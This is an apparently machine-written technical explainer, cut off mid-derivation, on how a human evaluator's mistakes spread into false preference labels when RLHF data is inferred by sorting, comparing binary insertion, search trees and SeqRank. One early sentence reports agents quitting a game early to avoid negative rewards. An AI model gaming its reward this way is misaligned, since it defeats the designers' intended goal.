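# How evaluator mistakes spread when preference data is collected by sorting

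## From human comparisons to a ranking and a reward model

Preference data records which of two outputs someone judged to be better. Developers collect it when they cannot write what they want as a formula, such as a simulated robot backflip that looks right or a more helpful chatbot answer. They use the data to train a reward model, which gives every output a score, and then train the AI system to produce outputs with high scores. This process is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

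In the usual design, the evaluator (normally a person) compares unrelated pairs of outputs. Some designers instead run a sorting algorithm and have the evaluator make each comparison it requires. They then use the resulting ranking to assign a preference label to every pair of items, including the many pairs the evaluator never saw. This saves a lot of labour, but one mistaken answer can produce many false labels. The number of false labels depends on the sorting method and the kind of mistake.

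### How comparisons train a reward model

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error against a reward that a designer specifies beforehand, often badly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. According to the survey, two groups independently proposed the alternative of learning the agent's goal from comparisons in 2011.

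Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their evaluators watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. They could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them, and declined pairs were left out of the data. The agent trained against the current reward model while evaluators compared new clips and the reward model learned from their answers. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. On simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 answers performed nearly as well as agents with access to the true reward. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 answers, were more mixed.

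To get from answers to scores, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 in which the chance of preferring one item grows with the difference between the two items' scores. Write r(A) for the score of clip A. Then

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the gap between the scores matters. With no gap the model predicts a coin flip, with a gap of 1 it predicts that the evaluator picks the higher-scoring clip 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the answers, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

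loss = −[ y · log P(A beats B) + (1 − y) · log P(B beats A) ]

averaged over all labelled pairs, where y is 1 if A won, 0 if B won and ½ for a tie. Suppose the reward model already scores A above B by 2. A label that agrees costs 0.13, and a label that disagrees costs 2.13. The disagreeing label also pulls on the scores about seven times as hard. So a false label does most of its harm on pairs that the reward model would otherwise have placed far apart.

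Christiano and colleagues softened this by assuming that in 10% of cases the evaluator answers at random. They reasoned that people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the better clip is obvious, whereas the plain Bradley–Terry formula gives such mistakes a probability near zero. With the adjustment, the predicted chance of a wrong answer never falls below 5%, so the loss from a single false label never exceeds about 3.

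This method is still in use. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) presents the same model and loss as the standard way to learn a reward from pairwise labels. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses the Bradley–Terry model as one of two options for training the reward model. Its evaluator is a vision-language model, an AI system that takes in images as well as text.

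The loss does not depend on where a label came from, so if a designer adds a label that no evaluator gave, it counts exactly as much as a real answer.

### Why a designer might sort

A set of n items contains n(n−1)/2 pairs. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) represents the data as a directed graph, with a dot for each clip and an arrow for each answer, so the graph can have at most n(n−1)/2 arrows. For 1,000 clips, that is 499,500. An evaluator who takes three to five seconds per pair would need between 416 and 694 hours to answer them all, so in practice designers fix a budget and label a small fraction of the pairs.

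*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes drawing pairs independently as the usual way to choose which ones evaluators compare. Christiano and colleagues instead trained several reward models and sent evaluators the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most, although in some tasks this did worse than choosing at random. With either method, each answer from an evaluator gives one label.

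Sorting gets more preference labels from each human comparison by assuming transitivity, which means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A and C are then an inferred pair, because no evaluator compared them directly. Once the items are fully ordered, every pair has a label.

Sorting items takes far fewer comparisons than asking about every pair. There are n! = n × (n−1) × … × 1 ways to arrange n items. Each comparison splits the remaining arrangements into two groups and rules out one group. In the worst case the larger group remains, so no method can guarantee ruling out more than half. Narrowing n! arrangements down to one therefore takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, and good algorithms come close to this. Binary insertion, which places items one at a time by repeatedly halving the stretch of the list where the new item could belong, needs at most 8,977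 comparisons for 1,000 items, against a theoretical minimum of 8,530.

| Items | Minimum comparisons, log₂(n!) | Labelled pairs, n(n−1)/2 | Pairs per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 45 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 525 | 4,950 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 8,530 | 499,500 | 58.6 |
| 10,000 | 118,459 | 49,995,000 | 422 |

The last column shows the feedback efficiency, the number of training pairs per answer from the evaluator. It is 1 for independent pairs, whatever the size of the data set, but with sorting it grows roughly in proportion to n / log n.

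The gain is smaller than it looks in the table, because a sort uses many answers on few items. The 700 answers from the robotics experiments could cover up to 1,400 different clips if the pairs were drawn independently, and would give 700 labels. In an ideal sort, the same number of answers would cover 125 clips and give 7,750 labels. It is an empirical question whether a reward model learns more from many labels on few clips or from few labels on many clips. One of Choi and colleagues' arguments for sorting is that a ranking carries information about the strength of preferences. If C beats B and B beats A, then C probably beats A by more than it beats B. A reward model can learn this if it trains on all three pairs, but not if each clip appears in only one comparison.

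Researchers also use rankings on a smaller scale. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, a 2026 paper on learning rewards for a racing game and other tasks, experts ranked small groups of recorded drives from most aggressive to most timid, and the researchers turned each ranking into pairwise labels, ten for a group of five. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) reports a test on two simulated tasks, driving and landing a spacecraft, with 25 queries each. The system learned as much per query from full rankings of three options as from choices of a single favorite among five. A person can rank three or five things at a glance but not a thousand, so an algorithm has to assemble longer rankings from comparisons.

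### One slip in eight thousand

In February 2022, Jan, a doctoral student in computational neuroscience in Frankfurt, published *Inferring utility functions from locally non-transitive preferences* on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment. The post uses a textbook method to extract a person's utility function, a numerical measure of how much they value each possible outcome. The method sorts the outcomes from worst to best and gives the worst a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. Then, for each outcome in between, it finds the gamble between worst and best that the person considers exactly as good. Jan estimated that sorting 1,000 outcomes would take 3,000 comparisons, or an afternoon's work, but warned that every comparison would have to be right because the sorting algorithm might be unable to recover from a single mistake.

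The figure of 3,000 is wrong because it calculates n log n with a base-10 logarithm (1,000 × 3). Each comparison has two possible answers, so the logarithm should be base 2. Three thousand two-way answers can distinguish at most 2³⁰⁰⁰ arrangements, a 904-digit number, but the number of ways to arrange 1,000 items has 2,568 digits. The minimum is the 8,530 comparisons given in the table, which would take seven to twelve hours at three to five seconds each. The post makes the same error for 100,000 outcomes, where its figure of 500,000 comparisons should be about 1.5 million. The correction doesn't weaken Jan's argument, since it means the evaluator has nearly three times as many chances to make a mistake.

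A commenter raised a different objection, that the construction doesn't need the sort. The gambles involve only the worst and best outcomes, and the number of comparisons needed to find those grows in proportion to n (1,498 are enough for 1,000 outcomes). Jan agreed, saying the sorting step came from a proof sketch on Wikipedia, and added that a sorted list would be a decent second best if the gambles proved impractical. Sorting is therefore largely avoidable for utility functions, but a designer who wants labels for all 499,500 pairs still needs it, because the labels come from the full order.

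The worry is sound. An efficient sort saves comparisons by skipping every one whose result already follows from earlier answers, but only those comparisons could expose a mistake. The evaluator's answers therefore always fit some consistent order, even when some are false, and nothing in the record marks that order as wrong. Picking out one arrangement of 1,000 items takes 8,529.4 bits of information, and 8,530 two-way answers supply at most 8,530 bits, which leaves almost nothing for checking. Jan half-jokingly recommended bogosort, an algorithm that shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order, but this fails too because testing the order also takes comparisons that the evaluator can get wrong.

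Jan's own answer was to give up sorting and fit a neural network to the comparisons. The warning also combines two separate claims, that a sort cannot repair a mistake and that the mistake is serious, and the first does not imply the second. If a sort leaves one pair of neighbours the wrong way round in a ranking of 1,000 items, the mistake is never repaired, but hardly anyone would care.

Transitivity can also fail when the evaluator makes no mistake. Choi and colleagues assume transitivity but concede that it may not always hold in practice. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2022) used response times and choice frequencies to separate noise from real preferences in two data sets, and concluded that a substantial proportion of people's transitivity violations were genuine. If an evaluator sincerely prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a sort that gets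 the first two answers will rank A above C without that comparison being made, although the evaluator would have said the opposite. A Bradley–Terry fit to all three answers would give the items equal scores, which fairly represents the cycle. Sorting hides the cycle, and the resulting order depends on which two comparisons the evaluator was asked to make.

Letting evaluators decline a comparison causes a related problem. Christiano and colleagues left a pair out of the data if the evaluator could not compare it. A sort needs that answer before it can place the item, so the designer must either make the evaluator guess or add a rule for such cases.

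### Four ways to be wrong

How far a mistake spreads and how much work it takes to guard against it depend on what we assume about mistakes. From here on, we assume that a true order exists. Research on sorting with unreliable answers mostly uses one of four models of error.

The simplest error model assumes that each comparison comes out wrong with the same probability p, the error rate, whichever items are involved, and that repeated answers to the same question are independent. At p = 5%, an evaluator who answers 8,530 comparisons gets about 427 of them wrong. Even at an error rate of one in 10,000, the chance of finishing without a mistake is only 43%. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate per question from 5% to 0.7%, for three times the labour.

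Real evaluators presumably find some pairs harder than others, so a second model makes errors more likely between close items. The Bradley–Terry model is one example. With a score gap of 0.1, it predicts a wrong answer 48% of the time. This matters more for sorting than for random pairs, because sorting requires more of these difficult comparisons. If two neighbours in a ranking were never compared directly, the answers would fit equally well with the two swapped. A complete sort of 1,000 items must therefore include direct comparisons of all 999 pairs of neighbours, whereas 8,530 randomly drawn pairs would include only about 17 of them. The higher error rate is partly offset because confusing two neighbours does less damage than confusing the best item with the worst.

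Persistent errors recur every time the same comparison comes up. An evaluator who misunderstands the task, or who is fooled by a clip in which a robot hand only seems to grasp the object, will give the same wrong answer each time. Majority voting over repeats of one question then wastes money, because all 427 wrong answers stay wrong. They can be corrected only by comparing the same items with other items. Persistence does not determine which pairs the errors affect, so researchers can combine it with a fixed error rate or with one that depends on how close the two items are.

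The last model doesn't use probability. It allows a fixed number of false answers, k, which can fall anywhere, including where they do the most harm. A method that works under this model comes with a guarantee that the probabilistic models don't fully provide. The assumption fits human feedback poorly, because nobody knows k in advance and a person who answers ten times as many questions will probably make more mistakes. But the model is useful for working out the most harm a single wrong answer can do.

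### Measuring the damage

Suppose the true order of five items, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D, E. B, C, D and E are already sorted correctly, and A is new. The procedure compares A with a pivot, which is one of the items already placed. It picks D, and the evaluator wrongly prefers D to A. The procedure then compares A with E, and the evaluator correctly prefers A. A is therefore placed between D and E, and the inferred ranking is B, C, D, A, E.

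An inverted pair is a pair of items whose order in the inferred ranking is the reverse of their true order. This ranking has three: A with B, A with C and A with D. The evaluator compared only A with D and got it wrong. The other two pairs were inferred, so one wrong answer produced three false labels among the ten that the ranking yields.

Displacement is the number of ranks between an item's inferred place and its true place. A belongs first but is ranked fourth, so its displacement is 3. B, C and D have each moved up one rank, so each has a displacement of 1, and E has not moved, so its displacement is 0. The table compares this ranking with two others that are wrong in different ways.

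| Inferred ranking | Inverted pairs (of 10) | Largest displacement | Total displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, D, A, E | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B, A, D, C, E | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| E, B, C, D, A | 7 | 4 | 8 |

The total displacement is always between one and two times the number of inverted pairs, but the two measures are useful for different purposes. If every pair in the ranking becomes a training label, the share of inverted pairs is the share of false labels. Independently drawn pairs with error rate p produce a share p of false labels, so a sort amplifies the evaluator's mistakes if its share is above p and reduces them if it is below. Displacement shows how far a single item is from its correct place. In the second ranking, no item is more than one place off, so a reward model trained on it would still score items in roughly the right order. In the third, the worst item is at the top, and an agent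 trained to get high scores would learn to imitate it.

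## One wrong answer in binary insertion and in a search tree

Binary insertion and search trees both add items one at a time, and both use each answer to rule out part of the existing ranking. They choose the next pivot differently, so the same wrong answer can produce two different rankings.

This section starts with binary insertion because other methods build on it. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) notes that two earlier algorithms for sorting with unreliable answers use it as their outer framework. Choi and colleagues also use it to build their training data.

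### The two procedures

Binary insertion keeps one sorted list. To add an item:

1. Treat the whole list as the stretch where the new item could belong.
2. Ask the evaluator to compare the new item with the middle item of the stretch. If the stretch has two middle items, use the later one (the upper midpoint).
3. If the new item wins, keep only the part of the stretch above the pivot. If it loses, keep only the part below.
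4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing is left of the stretch, and insert the item at that point.

A search tree stores the same ranking as a branching structure. Each item has room for a left branch, which holds items ranked worse than it, and a right branch, which holds items ranked better. The first item becomes the root. To add another:

1. Ask the evaluator to compare the new item with the root.
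2. Go right if the new item wins and left if it loses.
3. Compare it with whatever item is there, and continue in the same way until the branch is empty.
4. Attach the new item at that spot.

The ranking from worst to best is everything in the root's left branch, then the root, then everything in its right branch, with each branch ordered by the same rule.

In the list, the pivot is the item currently in the middle, which changes as the list grows. In the tree, an item stays where it was first placed, so a later item can reach it only by passing the same pivots and getting the same answers. But fixed positions can make the tree lopsided. If the items arrive already sorted, the tree becomes a single chain, and an item better than all the others must be compared with each of them.

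### The same mistake in both

Suppose the items are numbers, a higher number is better, and lists run from worst to best. The list so far is 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14. Items 3, 5 and 7 then arrive in that order. The evaluator makes one mistake, preferring 3 to 8, and answers every other question correctly.

| New item | Answers, in order | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | beats 8 (wrong), loses to 12, loses to 10 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 3, 10, 12, 14 |
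| 5 | beats 3, loses to 12, loses to 10 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 3, 5, 10, 12, 14 |
| 7 | beats 3, loses to 12, loses to 10, beats 5 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 3, 5, 7, 10, 12, 14 |

The wrong answer puts 3 just after 8. The list now has eight items and its upper midpoint is 3, so the procedure compares 5 with 3 first. The evaluator correctly prefers 5, and the procedure discards everything below 3, including the place between 4 and 6 where 5 belongs. The same thing happens to 7. The final ranking has six inverted pairs: 3 with 4, 6 and 8; 5 with 6 and 8; and 7 with 8. Half of them involve 5 or 7, even though the evaluator made no mistake about either item.

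A search tree can hold the same seven items without moving any of them once they are placed. Its root is 8, the root's children are 4 and 12, and below those are 2, 6, 10 and 14. Item 3 wrongly beats 8, loses to 12 and then to 10, and ends up on 10's left. Item 5 also starts at the root, which is still 8. It loses to 8, beats 4, loses to 6, and lands in the right place. Item 7 does too, so only 3 is out of place.

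| | Bisected list | Unchanging tree |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred ranking | 2, 4, 6, 8, 3, 5, 7, 10, 12, 14 | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 3, 10, 12, 14 |
| Comparisons for 3, 5 and 7 | 10 | 9 |
| Inverted pairs (of 45) | 6 | 5 |
| Displacement of 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Total displacement | 12 | 10 |

The tree has fewer inverted pairs than the list, although it puts 3 further from its true place. In the list, 5 and 7 also ended up on the wrong side of 8, so fewer items separate 3 from its true place.

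The outcome of this example depends on how the procedure chooses the middle item and on the order in which items arrive. If the procedure used the lower of two middle items, it would compare 5 with 8 first, and the list would end with the same ranking as the tree. If 5 and 7 arrived before 3, the middle item would be 7 when 3 arrived, and a wrong answer there would invert four pairs without misdirecting any other item.

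### Why the tree contains the mistake

In the unchanging tree, 3 can never send another item the wrong way. It sits in the right branch of 8, so every later item that reaches it has already been judged better than 8. If those answers are correct, each of these items is also better than 3 and correctly goes to its right. Nothing ever comes between 8 and 3, so 3 stays directly beside the pivot that the evaluator misjudged. Some methods for correcting errors use this by asking again about an item's neighbours.

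Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, prove the general rule for quicksort, which makes the same comparisons as a search tree. If the only wrong answer comes from comparing an item of true rank i with a pivot of true rank q, the final ranking has exactly |i − q| inverted pairs. Here 3 has rank 2 and 8 has rank 7 among the ten items, so there are five inverted pairs.

Five inverted pairs is also the fewest possible for any ranking that puts 3 above 8. Item 5 truly belongs above 3 and below 8, but it cannot be in both positions if 3 is above 8, so at least one of those two pairs must be inverted. The same is true of 4, 6 and 7, and the pair of 3 and 8 makes five. So once the procedure has accepted the wrong answer, an unchanging tree produces as few inverted pairs as any method could.

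A list loses this protection because an item can be compared with 3 without first being compared with 8. Rebalancing a tree can have the same effect. Many search trees stay shallow by using rotations, which lift one item and lower another. A rotation preserves the ranking but changes which comparisons come next. Suppose an AVL tree, a common self-balancing design, has 8 at the root and 12 on its right. If 3 wrongly beats 8 and then loses to 12, the right side becomes too deep, and the standard repair lifts 3 to the root, with 8 on its left and 12 on its right. The ranking is still 8, 3, 12. When 5 arrives, it is compared with 3 first and wins, then loses to 12, so it ends up above 8, just as in the bisected list.

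The harm from such pivots can build up in a long list. Suppose the evaluator wrongly prefers a new item to the middle item of a list of 500, and another 500 items then arrive in random order. The misplaced item starts beside the middle and drifts away slowly, because new items fall above and below it in nearly equal numbers. By a rough calculation that ignores how later mistakes shift the middle, it is the first pivot about 30 times. Each time, any newcomer that belongs between the misplaced item and the old middle item goes to the wrong side and may later misdirect others. Early mistakes are therefore more dangerous than late ones in a bisected list. The timing of a mistake makes no difference in an unchanging tree. For example, misjudging 3 against 8 puts five pairs in the wrong order whether 3 arrives before or after 5 and 7.

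### How far a wrong answer moves an item

How far a wrong answer misplaces an item depends mostly on how early it comes in that item's search. Item 3 would have landed between 4 and 6, one rank from its true place, if the evaluator had judged it correctly against 8 but wrongly against 4.

To put this in general terms, take a balanced tree that will eventually hold M items, and call the root depth 1. The root divides all M items in half. A pivot at depth 2 divides half of them, and a pivot at depth d divides a stretch of about M/2^(d−1). An item that reaches this pivot can belong anywhere in the stretch, so its distance from the pivot is anything from zero to M/2^d, and the average is

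average displacement from an error at depth d ≈ M / 2^(d+1)

This is also the average number of inverted pairs, because the item ends up beside the misjudged pivot. The next table applies the formula to a perfectly balanced tree of 1,023 items. The last column gives each depth's share of the expected damage if every comparison has the same error rate.

| Depth of pivot | Comparisons | Average displacement after an error | Share of all inverted pairs |
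|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (root) | 1,022 | 256 | 50.4% |
| 2 | 1,020 | 128 | 25.2% |
| 3 | 1,016 | 64 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 1,008 | 32 | 6.2% |
| 5 | 992 | 16 | 3.1% |
| 6 to 9 | 3,136 | 4 | 2.6% |

Comparisons with the root make up one eighth of the total, but errors in them cause half of the damage. The deepest four levels take up 38% of the evaluator's work, but errors there cause less than 3% of the damage. A designer who can repeat only some questions should therefore repeat the first one or two for each item.

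Adding up the depths gives the expected damage for the whole ranking. With independent errors at a small rate p, each new item causes about

p × (M/4 + M/8 + M/16 + …) ≈ pM/2

inverted pairs. M items cause about pM²/2, and the ranking contains about M²/2 pairs, so a fraction p of them is inverted. For the tree of 1,023 items the exact sum is 518,656 × p out of 522,753 pairs, or 0.99p. So a balanced tree neither amplifies the evaluator's mistakes nor reduces them.

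For binary insertion, p is a lower bound. Binary insertion still compares each item first with the middle of the list, then with the middle of a half, and so on, so the distances from item to pivot are about the same as in a balanced tree. Each wrong answer must therefore invert at least as many pairs as in the tree, and misplaced pivots add to that number.

### Trees that grow in random order

A tree that simply accepts items in random order is rarely balanced, because its root is just the first item to arrive. This makes errors more expensive in two ways. A random item is on average M/3 ranks from a random root, compared with M/4 from a root in the exact middle. Uneven splits also leave most items in the larger part, so the stretch still in question shrinks on average to two thirds of its size after each comparison and not to one half. The sum for each item becomes

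p × M/3 × (1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + …) = pM

which is twice as much as in the balanced tree. The share of inverted pairs is therefore about 2p.

Gui and Shen reach this figure by a different route. Take two items k ranks apart. The evaluator compares them only if one of the two becomes a pivot before any of the items between them, which happens with probability 2/(k+1). If the answer is wrong, it inverts k pairs. Each pair of items thus contributes 2pk/(k+1) inverted pairs on average. That is p for neighbours, 1.8p for items nine ranks apart, and close to 2p for the great majority. Distant items rarely face each other, but a mistake between them costs so much that the two effects nearly cancel. The exact expected total for n items is

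p × (n² + 3n − 2(n+1)Hₙ), where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

to which larger error rates add a correction. For 1,000 items this gives a share of 1.98p. For 10 items it gives only 1.46p, because neighbours make up more of the pairs.

The tree also needs more comparisons if it is never rebalanced. For 1,000 items, it needs 10,986 on average, 22% more than binary insertion needs at worst.

### Larger error rates

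All these sums are first-order calculations, which add up the damage each possible mistake would do if it were the only one. This is accurate when p is small enough for mistakes to be rare. With more mistakes, two of them can partly cancel or damage the same pairs, and an item already in the wrong branch is compared with pivots that the calculation does not account for. Gui and Shen also prove a limit on the error in such a sum, but the limit is loose because it covers a very broad class of procedures. For 1,000 items, it guarantees a useful answer only if p is below about one in 200 billion.

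For trees grown in random order, an earlier analysis shows that the approximation holds up much better than that. Alonso, Chassaing and colleagues, in *Quicksort with unreliable comparisons*, studied independent errors at any constant rate p. From their result for very long lists, the share of inverted pairs is

p(2 − p) / (1 + 2p − 2p²)

The share of inverted pairs is 1.95% at p = 1%, almost exactly 2p. It is 8.9% at p = 5%, where 2p would be 10%, and 32% at p = 25%. At p = 50%, the answers are random and half of the pairs are inverted. If every pivot is instead the median of the items that reach it, the same method of calculation gives a share of p at every error rate. The doubling therefore comes from uneven splits, and it fades as the answers approach pure noise.

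Alonso and colleagues also found that random variation in the number of inverted pairs does not average out in long lists. When p is small but the list is long enough to contain many errors, the standard deviation is still about 29% of the mean. The first few pivots determine the size of the stretches where a wrong answer inverts many pairs, and a longer list does not have more of these early pivots.

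In *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning*, Maystre and Grossglauser (2017) give an error bound that holds for any number and pattern of wrong answers. In quicksort, and so in a tree that never rebalances, the total displacement is at most twice the sum of the rank gaps between the items in each misjudged pair. This bound does not hold for a bisected list. In the worked example, the evaluator misjudged only the pair 3 and 8, which are five ranks apart, so the bound for a tree is 10. The total displacement was 10 in the tree and 12 in the list.

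### Many false labels, few culprits

In the balanced tree of 1,023 items, 8,194 answers produce 522,753 labels, or 63.8 labels per answer. A wrong answer makes 63.3 labels wrong on average. The sort multiplies true and false labels by nearly the same factor, so their proportions hardly change.

If an evaluator is wrong once in a thousand comparisons, a designer who uses the 8,194 questions on independent pairs gets about 8 false labels, while one who uses them to sort gets about 519. Sorting produces more than sixty times as many false labels, but the share is 0.1% in both cases. The 256 false labels produced by one wrong answer don't by themselves make sorting reckless, because the same procedure also produced half a million correct labels.

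The false labels from sorting differ from independent errors mainly in being concentrated on a few items. If the evaluator had answered all 522,753 questions directly, with the same error rate, about 523 labels would be false, and nearly two thirds of the items would be involved in at least one mistake. In the sorted data, each of the 519 false labels involves one of about eight misplaced items. An item that the evaluator misjudged against the root has 256 false labels on average, all erring in the same direction.

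Having the false labels concentrated on a few clips probably matters for a reward model. When false labels are scattered, each clip has hundreds of true labels to outweigh the occasional false one. But when a clip is misplaced, every label comparing it with the clips it wrongly passed is false. The reward model can still score the clip correctly if it resembles others that the evaluator ranked correctly. Only eight clips are misplaced, though, so finding and removing them would remove all the false labels.

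### When mistakes fall on close pairs

The analysis so far assumes a constant error rate. If mistakes occur mainly between close items, sorting is much more accurate, because each mistake moves an item only a few ranks.

Errors spread much less under the Bradley–Terry model. Maystre and Grossglauser rely on a 2008 theorem by Nir Ailon: when quicksort runs on Bradley–Terry answers, it puts two items in the wrong order with the same probability as the evaluator would if asked to compare them directly. This holds even if the evaluator never compares them, so inferring their order adds no error and the doubling disappears. They also show that the largest displacement grows only in proportion to log n if scores are spread evenly along the ranking on average. With a constant error rate, by contrast, one wrong answer at the root can send an item almost from one end of the ranking to the other.

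Suppose 1,000 items have scores spaced 0.1 apart, so that comparing neighbours is close to a coin flip. The evaluator gets items ten ranks apart wrong 27% of the time, and items fifty ranks apart less than 1% of the time. Building a search tree by inserting the items in random order involves comparing many close pairs, so roughly 18% of the answers will be wrong, nearly 2,000 in all. About 6,600 of the 499,500 inferred labels (1.3%) will be false. On average, each wrong answer causes three or four false labels, compared with about 90 when the error rate is small and the same for every pair.

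Some old evidence suggests that people behave more like this than like a biased coin. In *Collecting paired-comparison data with a sorting algorithm* (Whaley, 1979), 12 adults judged which of two rectangles on a screen was larger. Each person compared all 136 pairs of 17 rectangles and also completed a sort, which took 83 comparisons on average. The sort used Shell's algorithm, which compares widely separated positions in the list first and then closer ones.

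People were right 86% of the time when they judged every pair but only 75% of the time during the sort, because the sort kept presenting rectangles of similar size. The sorted rankings were still nearly as good. Whaley measured agreement with the true sizes by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The sorted rankings scored 0.77, meaning that 11.5% of pairs were inverted, and the rankings from all 136 comparisons scored 0.82, or 9% inverted. In Whaley's simulations, an evaluator who was wrong on a random 25% of answers scored only 0.64, or 18% inverted. Whaley concluded that people's mistakes cluster on small differences. This evidence is limited to twelve people and a task with a measurable right answer, and judging which of two chatbot answers is more helpful may well produce other kinds of error.

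How far the picture softens depends on what happens with easy pairs. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025), which simulates annotators judging media bias, uses a curve that makes this explicit. If Δ is the difference between two items' scores, then

P(correct) = ½ + (p_max − ½)(1 − e^(−Δ/τ))

Accuracy is 50% for identical items and rises towards a ceiling, p_max, as the items get further apart, at a rate set by τ. If the ceiling is 100%, mistakes between distant items almost disappear, but if it is 95%, the evaluator still gets one in twenty of these easy comparisons wrong, and these are the mistakes that move an item hundreds of ranks.

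Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers caps the chance of a correct answer at 95%. In a long ranking built by inserting items into a search tree in random order, a constant 5% error rate inverts about 9% of pairs, while the errors on close calls in the example above invert 1.3%. An evaluator's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how accurate the ranking will be. Someone who gets 20% of the answers wrong, all on close calls, can produce a better ranking than someone who gets 5% wrong through lapses of attention.

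## SeqRank: a comparison tree with the best clip at its root

Hwang, Lee and colleagues introduced SeqRank, an early system for training robots on inferred pairs, in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). SeqRank uses one answer to add a new clip, while binary insertion needs up to nine to place a clip in a sorted list of 500. SeqRank doesn't find the full order, so it infers far fewer pairs than a sort does, but it covers more clips with the same number of answers.

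The design was also meant to make the evaluator's job easier. Hwang and colleagues point out that with independent pairs, an evaluator has to keep track of 2N clips to give N answers. SeqRank needs only N + 1 clips, because every question after the first reuses a clip from an earlier one.

### Two ways to choose the pivot

SeqRank draws clips at random from recordings of the agent's behaviour and has the evaluator compare each newcomer with one earlier clip. It comes in two versions:

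- In sequential comparison, the newcomer meets the clip that arrived just before it.
- In root comparison, it meets the best clip so far, which sits at the root of a tree. A newcomer that loses goes directly below the root. A newcomer that wins becomes the new root, with the whole old tree beneath it.

Both versions then add every pair that follows by transitivity. In the tree, each clip therefore beats every clip below it, while two clips on separate branches get no label. SeqRank starts again with new clips each time it updates the reward model.

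Hwang and colleagues give an example with ten clips whose true rewards, in order of arrival, are 2, 5, 1, 8, 6, 4, 3, 7, 9 and 10. Both versions use nine answers. In sequential comparison, pairs can be inferred only within an unbroken rise or fall in reward. The fall from 8 through 6 and 4 to 3, for instance, gives six labels from three answers, and the full sequence gives 15. In root comparison, the clip with reward 9 is compared only with the clip with reward 8, but that one answer gives labels against all eight earlier clips, and the full sequence gives 26. This order suits root comparison because the best clips come last. If the best clip had come first, root comparison would have given nine labels from nine answers.

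The average for root comparison is easy to work out. The kth clip is the best so far with probability 1/k, and then it adds k − 1 labels. Otherwise it adds one. On average it adds

(1/k)(k − 1) + (1 − 1/k) = 2(1 − 1/k)

labels, so M clips give 2(M − H_M), where H_M is again 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M. The feedback efficiency approaches 2 in a long session and is 1.86 in a session of 50 answers.

For sequential comparison, Hwang and colleagues calculate an efficiency of 1/(e − 2), or 1.392, but the true figure is slightly higher. Two clips that arrive d places apart get a label if the clips from one to the other steadily rise or fall, which has probability 2/(d+1)!. Summing over all d gives 1 + 1/3 + 1/12 + … = 2(e − 2), or 1.437. The paper's calculation treats the clips after each rise or fall as freshly shuffled, although their likely order depends on where the previous run ended. With four clips,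 its formula gives 3.72 labels, while counting over every possible ordering gives an average of 3.75.

Both versions produce far fewer labels per answer than a sort. Choi and colleagues measured about 2.2 for SeqRank and 11.3 for their own system, which uses binary insertion.

### A weak clip at the root

Suppose six clips, numbered by true quality from 1 (worst) to 6 (best), arrive in the order 5, 3, 4, 1, 2, 6. The evaluator wrongly prefers 1 to 5 but makes every other comparison correctly.

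| Newcomer | Answer | Labels added | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | loses to 5 | 1 | none |
| 4 | loses to 5 | 1 | none |
| 1 | beats 5 (wrong) | 3 | 1 above 3, 4 and 5 |
| 2 | beats 1 | 4 | 2 above 3, 4 and 5 |
| 6 | beats 2 | 5 | none |

Six of the 14 labels are false, and three of those come from the evaluator's correct judgment that clip 2 is better than clip 1. When clip 2 replaces clip 1 at the root, it also inherits clip 1's false wins. Any mediocre clip can inherit them in the same way until a clip arrives that is truly better than clip 5. The evaluator's later answers can't reveal the mistake, because SeqRank never shows clip 5 to the evaluator again.

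Without the mistake, the same five questions would have given nine labels, all correct. The wrong answer raised the feedback efficiency from 1.8 to 2.8, so a designer who looked only at that number would think the session had gone unusually well.

### A strong clip turned away

Suppose the clips arrive in the order 2, 1, 6, 3, 4, 5, and the evaluator wrongly prefers 2 to 6. The misjudged clips are four ranks apart, as before, but the mistake produces only one false label at first. Clip 6 goes below clip 2 and stays there. Then 3, 4 and 5 each correctly beat the current root, and SeqRank infers that each also beats 6, so four of the 14 labels end up false.

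Each new root adds one false label, but only while the new roots are worse than the rejected clip. A steadily rising sequence like this one is the worst case. If 5 had arrived before 3 and 4, only two labels would have been false.

Mistakes of this kind are also rarer. As a session goes on, most newcomers are worse than the root, so the evaluator has many more chances to promote a weak clip than to reject a strong one. Suppose the evaluator wrongly promotes the kth clip, and the clips arrive in random order. On average about half of the clips so far are better than it. The next clip to take the root lies, on average, halfway between it and the top, so about a quarter of them are better than that one, then an eighth, and so on. The false labels add up to about

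k/2 + k/4 + k/8 + … = k

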